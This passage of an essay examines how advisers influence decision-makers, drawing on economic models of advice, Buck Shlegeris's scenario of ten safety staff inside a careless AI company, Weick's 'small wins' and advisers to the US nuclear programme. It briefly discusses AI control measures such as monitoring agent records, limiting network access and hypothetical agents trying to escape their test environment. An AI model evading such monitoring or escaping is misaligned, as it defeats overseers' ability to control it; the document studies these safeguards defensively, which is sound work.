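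Yet few owners let safety staff decide when to release a product. One good reason is that they don't know the adviser's bias. Suppose there is one chance in five that it is really 0.7, so that she would take extreme precautions with almost any system. The owner's expected loss from letting her decide is then 0.1, which is worse than deciding without advice. Because losses grow with the square of the bias, a small chance of extreme bias can outweigh the benefit of delegating to an adviser who is probably reasonable.

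The owner may also gain little by delegating the decision instead of just listening. Sørensen found in *Accept or Reject* that the two produce the same outcome when the decision is simply yes or no and the owner has no information of his own. Suppose he is willing to launch at any risk below 0.6. Without advice he launches, because the average risk is 0.5. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 says "stop" whenever the risk is above 0.55. When she does, he can infer that the risk averages 0.775, so he always obeys her, without giving up any formal power. He would even obey an adviser with a bias of 0.3, because her "stop" would still imply an average risk of 0.65. If he were choosing from a sliding scale instead, an adviser that biased could tell him nothing. An adviser whose views are far from the owner's may therefore have more influence over whether to launch than over how long to wait, provided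 the owner has no half-measures to choose from.

Having to persuade someone can also improve what an adviser studies. In the model of Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert chooses whether to learn about what matters to him or about what matters to the decision-maker. If the expert is given the power to decide, he learns what he needs to make the choice he prefers. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on such research, and under some conditions he learns things equally useful to both. The decision-maker then does better by listening to the expert than by delegating the decision to him. For the same reason, a safety adviser who has to convince a chief executive may find out how a safeguard affects customers as well as whether it works.

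An owner can also hand over part of the decision. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) studies an adviser who controls one of two connected activities. If the activities are complementary, so that more of one makes the other more valuable, her control of one can make her more honest about the other. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes communication worse. An owner might let safety staff set the rules for monitoring a model and choose the launch date himself, but Alonso's result suggests that this would help only if good monitoring made launching more worthwhile.

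### How a busy owner loses control

In Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), neither side starts out informed, and both have to work to find out which of several projects is any good. The owner succeeds with probability E and the adviser with probability e. The owner's favourite project is worth B to him, and the adviser's favourite is worth b to her. If her favourite goes ahead, he gets αB on average, and if his does, she gets βb. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when the two want similar things. The costs of their efforts are g_P(E) for the owner and g_A(e) for the adviser. When the owner has formal authority, the payoffs are:

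- Owner: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)
- Adviser: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

An informed owner picks the option he prefers, whatever the adviser says. If the owner has learned nothing and the adviser has learned something, he approves her proposal, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The adviser therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the owner is informed and e is the probability that the adviser is, although the owner could overrule her at any time.

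An owner with too many projects to supervise learns less about each, so E falls and real authority moves to the people below him, which can benefit him. Suppose B and b are both 1, α is 0.8, and the adviser's effort lowers her payoff by e²/2. She then chooses e = 1 − E, so she works less the more often she expects him to overrule her. Not counting his own effort, an owner who informs himself half the time gets 0.70, while one who never checks gets 0.80. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always be somewhat overloaded, because overload makes a promise not to interfere believable. But this depends on shared aims. If α is only 0.3, the owner who never checks gets 0.30, while the one who informs himself half the time gets 0.575.

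Hurry has the same effect as overload. In a version of the model where the owner investigates only after receiving a proposal, he spends less time investigating when the product will soon be out of date, and sometimes he approves the proposal without looking. In an AI company the proposal usually comes from the people who want to launch, so they would gain real authority in a race between companies. A safety adviser gains from the owner's hurry only if she brings a proposal of her own that he can approve quickly.

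An adviser may also withhold background information that would help the owner investigate for himself. In the model, she shares it only if β is greater than e. When their aims are far apart, she does better if he stays ignorant and has to rely on her.

The owner can encourage the adviser to work by building a reputation for overruling her only when a lot is at stake. He can also let staff act first and accept some loss if he reverses their actions later, much as OpenAI does with serious monitoring alarms.

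Another reason to delegate, according to Aghion and Tirole, is to keep people willing to work for the organisation. The owner should give up a decision when his average loss from getting the adviser's favourite option instead of his own, B(1 − α), is small compared with her average loss from getting his, b(1 − β). That might be true of decisions about whether researchers can publish their findings, but it would seldom be true of a release, which affects the whole company. Aghion and Tirole add that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal.

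They also considered how an outsider might measure real authority. They warn that counting how often owners overrule their subordinates can mislead, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Few refusals could therefore mean that the owner trusts his safety staff or that the staff have given up asking.

### How an owner can spoil the advice

An owner's habits can make the advice he receives worse even if he and the adviser want the same thing. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) looked at workers whose pay depends on a supervisor's judgement of their work. The supervisor wants to reward effort but can't see the truth, so he compares the worker's report with his own impression. A worker who can guess that impression then moves her report towards it. Suppose an adviser measures a risk at 0.6, and the owner has revealed that he thinks it is about 0.2.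 If her promotion depends on his opinion of her judgement, she may well report 0.4. He takes this as partial support for his view, although she lowered the figure to bring it closer to his guess.

Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that workers stay honest, even though they won't work as hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get workers to be honest and work hard. They are right that firms don't always have to choose between the two, but such contracts probably have little to do with how companies promote safety researchers, because those promotions depend heavily on what managers think of the researchers.

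Advisers also tilt their recommendations towards what the owner will accept. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to an owner who can also reject them all. She shares his preferences between the projects but ignores what he would gain from doing none. If doing nothing is moderately attractive to him, she recommends a project that looks better to him, even when both would gain more from another one. For example, a tester might recommend an output filter because it is easy to demonstrate, although she thinks repairing the training data would do more good. The owner would accept her advice more often, but the system would be less safe than it could have been.

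Stephen Morris's 2001 paper *Political Correctness* describes an adviser who lies so that the owner will trust her later, because he suspects that she always favours one decision. Suppose he believes there is an even chance that she is an alarmist who calls every system dangerous. In fact she isn't, and she honestly reports tests that detect a real danger four times in five. If she gives a warning and the danger proves real, he should trust her less even though she was right. The chance that she is an alarmist rises to about 56%, because an alarmist would have been certain to give that warning. If she had said "safe", he would have known that she wasn't an alarmist, even if events then proved her wrong.

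In Morris's full model, the alarmist can also hide her leaning at times, but warnings still somewhat reduce the owner's trust in the honest adviser. If the honest adviser cares enough about future decisions, she stops reporting dangers, and in the extreme case the owner learns nothing from her, even though she shares his aims completely. She stays silent because she hopes to be useful later. Seneca may have reasoned similarly at Nero's court.

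*Dictators and Their Viziers*, a 2011 paper by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler who chooses his own adviser. A competent vizier is more dangerous to employ than a mediocre one because he can tell a strong plot from a weak one, and so knows when he would gain by betraying his master. Rulers in a weak position therefore choose loyalty over competence. A believable promise to punish failed plotters mildly would let a ruler keep more able people around him, but he can't make one. Machiavelli had warned about the very able minister, and in this model the ruler may see that danger and appoint someone less able.

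The model applies only partly to companies. A chief executive risks his job rather than his life, and an adviser threatens him only if she could help directors, regulators or rivals act against him. Still, an adviser who understands a company's safety problems well is also well placed to document them, so an insecure chief executive has some reason to prefer one who doesn't understand them well.

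### Advice against the adviser's leaning

A known bias can also make advice more persuasive. Randall Calvert's 1985 paper *The Value of Biased Information* models an adviser as an imperfect source who recommends some options more readily than others. A recommendation against her usual leaning is strong evidence, because she would rarely make it without good cause.

Suppose an owner thinks a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous and will stop the launch only if his estimate rises above 50%. He can consult an enthusiast, who says "stop" for 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, or a worrier, who says it for 98% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. If the enthusiast says "stop", the owner's estimate rises to about 90%, and he stops the launch. If the worrier says it, his estimate rises only to about 41%, and he launches anyway. He also launches if the worrier says "go", so the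 worrier's advice never changes his decision, even though it flags nearly every dangerous model.

An owner who leans towards launching therefore gets more useful information from an adviser who shares his leaning. Unlike a flatterer, the enthusiast sometimes says "stop". An adviser who never did would be as useless as the worrier. Even so, the enthusiast misses 60% of the dangers. To catch more of them, the owner would need a worrier who raised fewer false alarms.

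The advisers in Calvert's model don't plan ahead. A real adviser who understood his result might approve several doubtful launches so that the owner would believe her when she objected to a bad one, which is the behaviour that worried Morris. Whether that makes systems safer depends on how much harm those launches do and on whether she does object to the bad one.

### What changes with evidence and a wider audience

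Crawford and Sobel's model is least realistic for an adviser who can show her evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately modelled this case in 1981, assuming that she can withhold information but can't lie. A cautious adviser then keeps quiet only when silence would make the owner more careful than the evidence would. The owner knows this, so he treats silence as a sign of low risk and relaxes, which gives her a reason to disclose more. This continues until he takes silence to mean no risk at all. She then shows him everything, so even her warnings of high risk, which are the vaguest in Crawford and Sobel's model, become exact.

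However, the owner must know that the evidence exists. If the adviser might not have run the test, the owner can't tell whether she is silent because she is hiding a result or because she has none. Most safety advice probably falls between proof and cheap talk, since a tester can demonstrate one failure but not how often it will happen in use. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies a middle case in which the adviser can lie but incurs a penalty for it. The penalty lets her convey more than she could through cheap talk, although she may still exaggerate and the owner has to allow for that.

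Evidence also helps an owner who can't judge a proposal himself. As Aghion and Tirole point out, he can refuse to approve any proposal until the staff who want it prove that it wouldn't be disastrous. This gives his formal authority some use even when he knows much less than they do.

Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that an owner's private information can make the adviser's messages less informative. An owner who gathers his own evidence needs the adviser less, but he may lose some of what he gains because she tells him less.

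An owner who deals with the same adviser repeatedly can compare the adviser's earlier warnings with what happened. Repeated dealings also create Morris's problem, because they give the adviser a reputation to protect. In safety, the comparison often fails, because once the owner repairs a fault after a warning, nobody can tell whether the fault would have caused an accident.

A second adviser may help, but less than an owner might hope. In some models, an owner can learn the whole truth by comparing the reports of two experts who both know it exactly. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, required this result to hold even if the experts might make small errors, and found that they reveal only part of what they know. The best pair has small biases in opposite directions. An owner should therefore learn more from a slightly cautious researcher and a slightly eager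 product manager than from two extremists on opposite sides. These models leave out the pressure that advisers can put on an owner by acting together, as Xunzi's ministers did.

A wider audience can make an adviser more honest, as Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). Suppose the opening example also has a regulator who wants 0.1 more caution than the owner, so that the adviser's preferred level of caution is halfway between theirs. The adviser makes one public report and cares equally about both responses. If she exaggerates the risk, the owner's response moves closer to what she wants, but the regulator's moves further away. She therefore does best by reporting the exact risk, and both can believe her.

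In Feddersen and Gradwohl's model in *Decentralized Advice*, advisers who each hold one piece of the information tell a single listener nothing but can tell several listeners everything. Keeping advice secret removes the other listeners who would discourage exaggeration. Still, people often defend private advice as franker, and Prendergast's work on yes men gives that view some support if publicity makes disagreeing with the owner more embarrassing.

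Outside pressure can also change what the owner wants. Suppose he fears blame for an accident that follows a written warning, and so wants 0.04 more caution at every level of risk. The adviser's bias falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and she can send seven credible messages instead of three. If a competitor's launch instead makes him want 0.2 less caution, the bias rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and she can no longer tell him anything credible about how much caution to take, even though her aims and evidence haven't changed.

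## What can a few safety staff change without extra money or authority?

The owner in those economic models wants advice and only has to work out how far to trust it, but an AI company in a hurry may not want advice at all. In his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, imagines a company whose leaders sometimes talk about the dangers of AI but don't take seriously the possibility of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Ten employees are very worried about misalignment, but they have little money and no power to stop anything.

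Shlegeris finds it "scarily plausible" that this will happen, either at the leading AI company or at one of several roughly tied for the lead. He contrasts it with a standard that safety researchers often discuss, under which a developer would want less than a 1% chance of its AI escaping in the first year of use. He doubts that competing companies will meet that standard. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, his colleague Greenblatt (2025) later ranked several situations by how much political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of careful work. In Plan C, a leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and hardly any support from leadership.

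### What the ten could do

Shlegeris assumes that the company, like many start-ups, lets people who take on a job do it in their own way. The ten can therefore add safeguards without asking for much permission. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have some real authority because the owner is too busy to look. But they keep that authority only as long as nobody minds what they do. Shlegeris says they must make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

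Their measures therefore have to be cheap, and easy for everyone else to comply with. If a safeguard slows other engineers down, the company will remove it. The ten staff can build something as complicated as they like for their own use, but any part that affects a colleague's work has to be very simple. For example, they could write an elaborate program to search records of what the company's AI did overnight, but they probably couldn't require engineers to fill in a form each time they start an AI agent.

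Shlegeris gives the ten the same three jobs a responsible company would take on. They can gather concrete evidence of the risk to persuade more people at the company to act on it. They can add safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape or do serious damage. They can also do alignment research, aiming for a model whose judgement they would be as comfortable as possible relying on.

Gathering evidence may be difficult at such a company. A commenter on the essay pointed out that managers might forbid the research or its publication because the results could hurt the company, but might also distrust research done elsewhere. The commenter saw no way around this. Safety staff could partly get around it by demonstrating a failure on the company's own model and showing it to colleagues without publishing it.

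Far more people who worry about catastrophe would work outside the company than inside it, so Shlegeris wants outsiders to prepare research that the ten safety staff can use. If one careless company leads, he suggests its more responsible rivals should perhaps prioritize this research over making their own systems safer. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should focus on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave public research to people elsewhere.

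### How much computing power they would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten safety staff having 3% of the company's computing power. Greenblatt explained the figure in the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an equal share for ten of them would be 1%. He argued for more because others at the company would have their own reasons to want some of the work, such as monitoring how staff use AI or training a model to give forecasts and advice.

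Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google, started from the same 1% but guessed 0.3%. He reasoned that the ten wouldn't be doing the kind of research that needs the most computing power. Their work should also be worth less to the company than what its other researchers do, or the others would already be doing it. Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised a safety team when it pledged 20% of its existing computing power over four years. This is possible because these companies expand so quickly. Once a company's computing power has grown sevenfold, 3% of the new total is more than 20% of the old one.

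If the company spends $10 billion a year on computing, 3% is $300 million, or $30 million for each of the ten, while 0.3% is $3 million each. The critics are probably right that a company wouldn't give the larger sum to people working on a problem it doesn't believe in. But Shah thinks useful safety work is possible with 0.3%, so the scenario is still plausible even if he is right about the number.

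A smaller share of the company's computing power limits which safeguards the ten staff can run. With 3%, they could run monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's, which adds about 20% to a system's computing needs, on systems that use up to 15% of the total. With 0.3%, they could monitor only systems that use up to 1.5%, so they would have to pick the most dangerous ones or find a method that needs less computing power.

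### Colleagues, walls and hiring

Making other people's jobs harder may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Shah's biggest objection was that there are "approximately zero" useful measures that don't make anyone's job harder, because large computer systems and the companies that build them are so complicated. Another commenter agreed, adding that teams tend to move on once something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

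A defender of the essay replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly work on AI that the company uses internally. Shah himself made an exception for checking records of internal AI use after the event, which would inconvenience some people but probably not many, especially if the company could also get analyses it wanted from the same records. These replies keep the scenario plausible, but only with fairly few measures that the ten could take.

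A different commenter worried that the company would stop information from passing between its teams, so the ten couldn't inspect risky work themselves and would have to ask each team to do it for them. Shah answered that this can happen without anyone intending it, because information travels badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless someone works hard to fix it. If he's right, the problem is more likely than the commenter suggested. His first objection is also stronger, since pestering busy teams for information makes their jobs harder.

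The same commenter feared that the company would conclude that people who worry about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Shlegeris's advice to tread lightly partly addresses this, because if the ten rarely get in the way, managers have little reason to avoid hiring others like them. But it also gives the ten a reason to keep quiet about a real danger, as the honest adviser does in Morris's model. If AI eventually does most of the company's work, its leaders could also run a secret project with a few people they trust, who probably wouldn't include the ten.

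The choice of people matters too. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another commenter, said that Shlegeris far overestimated the influence of safety staff at such a company. Shah agreed that ten randomly picked safety researchers probably wouldn't achieve much, though a well-chosen ten might. The reply conceded that at least some of them would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which are unusual among safety researchers.

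### Cheaper safety or a bigger budget

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris assumes that the owner will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. An adviser can then help by finding a method that gives more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or by persuading the owner to accept a greater loss.

Suppose a company's AI agents have a 12% chance of causing a serious incident this year, and the owner will accept a 3% loss of output to reduce it. His advisers have three measures to offer, and their effects add up:

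| Measure | Output lost | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Check records of what the agents did | 1% | 2 points |
| Limit the agents' access to the network | 2% | 3 points |
| Correct the training data and retrain the model | 4% | 5 points |

Retraining would reduce output by more than the owner will accept, so his best choice is the other two measures, which lower the risk to 7%. If a researcher halves the output lost to retraining, the owner can combine it with the record checks and lower the risk to 5%. Persuading him to accept a 5% loss of output would achieve the same result with no new research. If both happen, he can use all three measures and lower the risk to 2%.

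Now suppose the company tolerates only a 1% loss, which is closer to the ten's situation. They can check the records, which leaves the risk at 10%. Halving the loss from retraining to 2% doesn't help them, because 2% is still too much. Outside research helps them only if it brings a measure's loss within their limit, so outsiders who want to help need to know how low that limit is.

The model fits an owner who shares the adviser's aims but must keep up with rivals. It also fits an owner who doesn't share those aims but will make concessions within a fixed budget, perhaps to keep valuable employees from quitting, and who lets the safety staff choose the concessions. Either way, the budget goes to the measures that reduce the risk most.

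Many owners, though, adopt safeguards to satisfy someone else, such as a regulator, the public or employees who know little about the subject. Suppose an outside assessor can verify only the limit on network access. The owner adopts that limit alone, and the risk stays at 9%. Raising his budget from 3% to 5% would change nothing, because he has already satisfied the assessor. An adviser would do better to make the record checks easy to verify, or to campaign for retraining specifically. In such cases, as Redwood Research point out, how easily people can understand and check a measure may matter more than its cost.

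Shlegeris has since become less keen on the approach in his essay. He still thinks that a few people adding measures that need few resources could reduce the risk, but he is now relatively more interested in pushing companies to accept bigger sacrifices. He says that looking at the problem from a company's side made his suggestions more practical, but he worries that it also biased him towards asking what people can do with little influence.

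### How one small change leads to another

His change of mind matters less if small measures lead to larger ones. In *Small Wins* (1984), the psychologist Karl Weick argued that they often do. Weick thought that describing social problems as enormous makes them harder to solve, because it alarms people, and alarmed people fall back on old habits and overlook details. He recommended going after small wins instead, defining a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance".

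One of his examples is William Ruckelshaus, who became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s. Ruckelshaus set aside most of his enormous task and found an obscure 80-year-old law to use against water pollution. On the agency's first day, he announced lawsuits against five large cities. Progress came quickly, and the agency followed it with a long series of further successes.

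According to Weick, a success attracts allies with ideas of their own, and money tends to go to people who are winning. Opponents may not notice a small change or may not think it worth fighting. Each attempt also shows where the resistance is. But he warned that small wins don't lead step by step to a goal, because each one changes the situation for the next. Anyone looking back can arrange scattered successes into a neat story of progress, so such a story is weak evidence that the early steps caused the later ones.

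Weick compared small wins to piles of paper. Someone interrupted while counting a thousand sheets may have to start again, but someone who sorts them into piles of a hundred loses little more than the current pile. He wrote that small wins "cannot unravel", but the ten people's could, since Shlegeris expects the company to remove any safeguard that annoys someone, and a safeguard for one model may not carry over to the next. Their work is more likely to last if other teams come to rely on it, because removing it would then be more trouble than keeping it.

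Ruckelshaus also had the power to sue. A better comparison for advisers is the Task Force on Gay Liberation, which couldn't order the Library of Congress to change its catalogue but persuaded it to. Until 1972 the library classified books about the gay liberation movement with those on abnormal sexual relations and sexual crimes. Afterwards it described entries under the old heading as varieties of sexual life. The old catalogue shows roughly what the library would have kept doing without the task force.

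Weick's best figures come from a study of five DuPont rayon factories between 1929 and 1960. Minor technical changes, such as the use of forklift trucks, accounted for over two-thirds of the fall in production costs. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, minor improvements had almost stopped. Weick thought the minor improvements might depend on the major change before them. If so, safety staff could keep improving how they monitor a model for a while, but eventually they would need the company to change how it builds the model.

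### Insiders with a cause

The employees who attempt such changes often have divided loyalties. *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) uses the term "tempered radicals" for people committed both to their organisation and to a cause that might conflict with its culture. Shlegeris's ten people fit this description well.

*The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004) describes how Barbara Waugh, a manager at Hewlett-Packard, held an event on environmental sustainability after the company cancelled all conferences to save money. Waugh had already spent eight months planning hers. Some of her speakers worked for important customers, so she renamed it a "customer visit", and 150 people attended in September 1998. Employees later formed a network of about 500, and the company began to prefer suppliers with sound environmental practices.

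Waugh clearly influenced the conference, because the company had already decided against holding it. Her influence on the choice of suppliers is much less certain, since Hewlett-Packard might have changed its purchasing anyway as concern about the environment grew. Meyerson found that small acts sometimes add up in ways that are hard to predict, but that people who want a big, specific change in policy or spending do better to act together. She interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who described themselves as agents of change. People who had tried and given up would be less likely to describe themselves that way, so her examples probably make success look more common than it is.

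CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism* describes a marketing executive at a cosmetics company who objected to advertisements that showed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies. She practised making her objection to trusted colleagues in another department before raising it formally. The company quickly withdrew several campaigns and added a woman of colour to the advertising team, and she found it easier to speak up afterwards. Weick would predict much the same, although the company gave up little by accepting the objection.

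Tempered radicals also risk giving up their cause. They feel torn most of the time, and some end the discomfort by leaving or by becoming like everyone else. CGO Insights warns that women who learn to be insiders may become less likely to use their position to press for wider changes. Hythloday said much the same about courtiers. The ten would also have to work by fitting in and choosing their moments.

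### When small steps make a bad plan easier to accept

Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, was more pessimistic than Weick. He argued that organisations change mainly in small increments that make sense to their top managers, and so they change too little and in the wrong ways. The ten people face the same problem, because the company will keep only the safeguards that fit its existing plans. It will most readily accept those that also improve the product, such as catching attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. But it would probably have adopted many of those anyway, so the ten may have the least influence there.

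A small step can do harm if it takes the place of a larger one. Suppose the ten add their record checks at the company with a 12% risk. The risk falls to 10%, and everyone feels reassured enough to go ahead. Without the checks, there was a chance, p, that the owner would have become alarmed and paid for all three measures, which would have cut the risk to 2%. The average risk without the checks is therefore 12 − 10p, in percentage points. The checks make things worse if p is above 0.2, because the average risk without them would then be below 10%.

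In Shlegeris's scenario, the leaders don't take misalignment seriously, so there is almost no chance that adding a safeguard will prevent something better, and the ten staff should usually add it. At a more careful company, that chance is higher. Small improvements are therefore easiest to justify under the worst owners, at least if we consider only their effect on risk and set aside any blame the staff may share for helping. Plato, by contrast, told advisers to refuse a ruler who wouldn't change his ways.

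An event such as an accident can also suddenly make a larger change more likely, and an adviser who still asks only for record checks would miss the opportunity. Small measures are more likely to lead to larger ones when they let people see the danger. If a filter silently blocks an AI agent's attempts to break out of its test environment, the owner may think the agent is harmless. Safety staff can give him a reason to pay for retraining by recording each attempt and showing him the record.

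## What did advisers change in the American nuclear weapons programme?

Some advisers to the American nuclear weapons programme urged presidents not to use or build a weapon, while others accepted the weapon and asked for small safeguards, such as a lock or a better switch. Most of the important documents are now public, and in a few cases they show what officials intended to do before they received the advice.

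### Using the bomb, 1945

The Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the atomic bomb, and Stimson advised President Truman. The committee had a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 1 June 1945 the committee concluded that the US should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

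Compton told the scientists at his Chicago laboratory about this conclusion, and seven of them replied in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that a surprise attack might ruin any chance of an international agreement on nuclear weapons, because nobody would trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and then used it. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was impossible, they wanted to put off even a demonstration, since it would start an arms race. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

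This advice recommended showing the bomb to the world if the Soviet Union was likely to accept international control, and hiding it for longer if not. It was hard to use because Stimson would have had to predict the Soviet response, a central question in postwar diplomacy, within a few weeks.

Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June and left it for Stimson with a note saying that it overlooked the lives a quick end to the war would save. Four days later the Panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems.

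On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its 1 June decision. The earlier decision is good evidence of what officials would have done without Franck's report, and they made the same decision after it. Ralph Bard, a more senior objector who was Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the committee, wrote on 27 June that Japan should get a few days' warning, but Truman never gave a specific warning about the bomb.

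The Panel had slightly more success with a smaller request, that the US tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. At the end of May, James Byrnes, the future Secretary of State, argued against telling Stalin. In June, however, the committee advised Truman to mention the weapon to the Soviets at the Potsdam conference, according to a government history hosted by OSTI. The Panel's request led at most to a vague remark by Truman, who told Stalin only that the US had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

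Leo Szilard, who had worked on Franck's report, then tried to reach Truman directly. He and 69 others signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went from Szilard to Compton, then through Kenneth Nichols, an army officer, to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and disliked Szilard. Groves didn't send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

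On 26 July the Allies published their surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's government rejected them. Truman had therefore met much of the petition's condition without knowing about it. A historian with only the petition and the declaration might well conclude that the scientists had persuaded him.

### Building the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In 1949 the scientists' advice did reach Truman. After the first Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the group, which included Fermi. All eight members at the October meeting opposed the effort.

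The advisers disagreed about what to do instead of building the hydrogen bomb. Six members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the US to promise unconditionally not to develop it, because they feared it could become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise, and thought the US could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. All eight believed that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to deter an attack or answer one. But they also estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, which gave a president worried about the Soviet Union a reason to start.

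In November, the Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman the scientists' report with its own memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Three commissioners opposed developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. The other two wanted to approach the Soviets in secret about international controls, and to go ahead if that failed and the military agreed. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, pointed out that Truman could reverse a decision against the bomb more easily than an order to proceed at full speed. But the commissioners also told Truman that only immediate, vigorous action would give reasonable assurance of keeping up with a Soviet effort.

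Truman referred the question to his Secretaries of State and Defense and to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that the scientists had gone beyond their jurisdiction, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. A congressional committee was also preparing to press for the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Lilienthal put his objections to Truman in a meeting of about seven minutes, and Truman decided to proceed.

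The order was narrower than the bomb's supporters wanted. Truman (1950) told Lilienthal to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. He also asked for a review of American strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a case for a large military build-up. Less than six weeks later, in early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb, according to The New York Review of Books. By then Britain had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed nuclear secrets to the Soviets.

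The scientists probably influenced how the government made the decision. The commission normally decided whether to develop new weapons, but its members were divided over this one and thought it too important to decide alone, so they took it to the president. The debate took three months. The delay had little effect on the result, because nobody had a workable design until 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one. The US tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

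The government did follow other advice in the same report, which was to produce more nuclear material, do more work on battlefield weapons, and research using a little fusion fuel to boost ordinary atomic bombs. But Truman had approved an increase in production earlier that October, so the advisers were most successful where he already agreed with them.

Herbert York, who had run a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the scientists' advice was basically correct. He argued that the US could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up without much danger. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have pressed ahead anyway and taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness. Both could be right, since York's argument didn't depend on Soviet restraint.

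The advice also damaged Oppenheimer's career. At his 1954 security hearing, the government's lawyer questioned him closely about having signed a statement that the bomb should never be produced, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He lost his access to nuclear secrets and therefore his role as an adviser.

### Why Hans Bethe joined the work

Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war. In 1949 he turned down Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb, partly because he thought even if America won a war with such weapons, it would not be worth living in afterwards. He criticised the bomb in public in early 1950. The Korean War began that June, and he soon started helping with the research.

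At Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954, Bethe said he had hoped to prove the hydrogen bomb impossible, which would have freed the United States and the Soviet Union from having to build it. Teller and Ulam's design ended that hope, and in 1952 Bethe spent months at Los Alamos leading the theoretical work. In 1954 he also said that his decision to do the work still troubled him and might have been wrong. He gave the *New York Times Magazine* another explanation in 1968, saying that someone else would do the work if he didn't, and that at Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He added that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

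If someone else would have done Bethe's work, his joining made little difference to whether the bomb was built. Joining could still have been worthwhile if it gave him influence later, which some officials also hoped for when they stayed in office during the Vietnam War. Bethe did become one of President Eisenhower's science advisers, and in 1958 he chaired a panel on whether the US could detect secret nuclear tests. The panel's work helped lead to the partial test ban of 1963. But Bethe was already famous for his wartime work, so Eisenhower might have appointed him even if he hadn't joined. In 1995 Bethe called on scientists in every country to stop developing nuclear weapons, a much clearer refusal than the one he gave in 1950.

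### Locks against unauthorised use

In 1958 Fred Iklé, a researcher at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, studied how a bomb might go off by accident or without permission. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) recommended locks on the weapons themselves and more use of sensors that keep a weapon from firing in the wrong conditions. For example, a sensor in a missile's warhead can block the firing circuit until it detects the acceleration of a launch, so a saboteur in a storeroom can't set the warhead off by connecting a battery.

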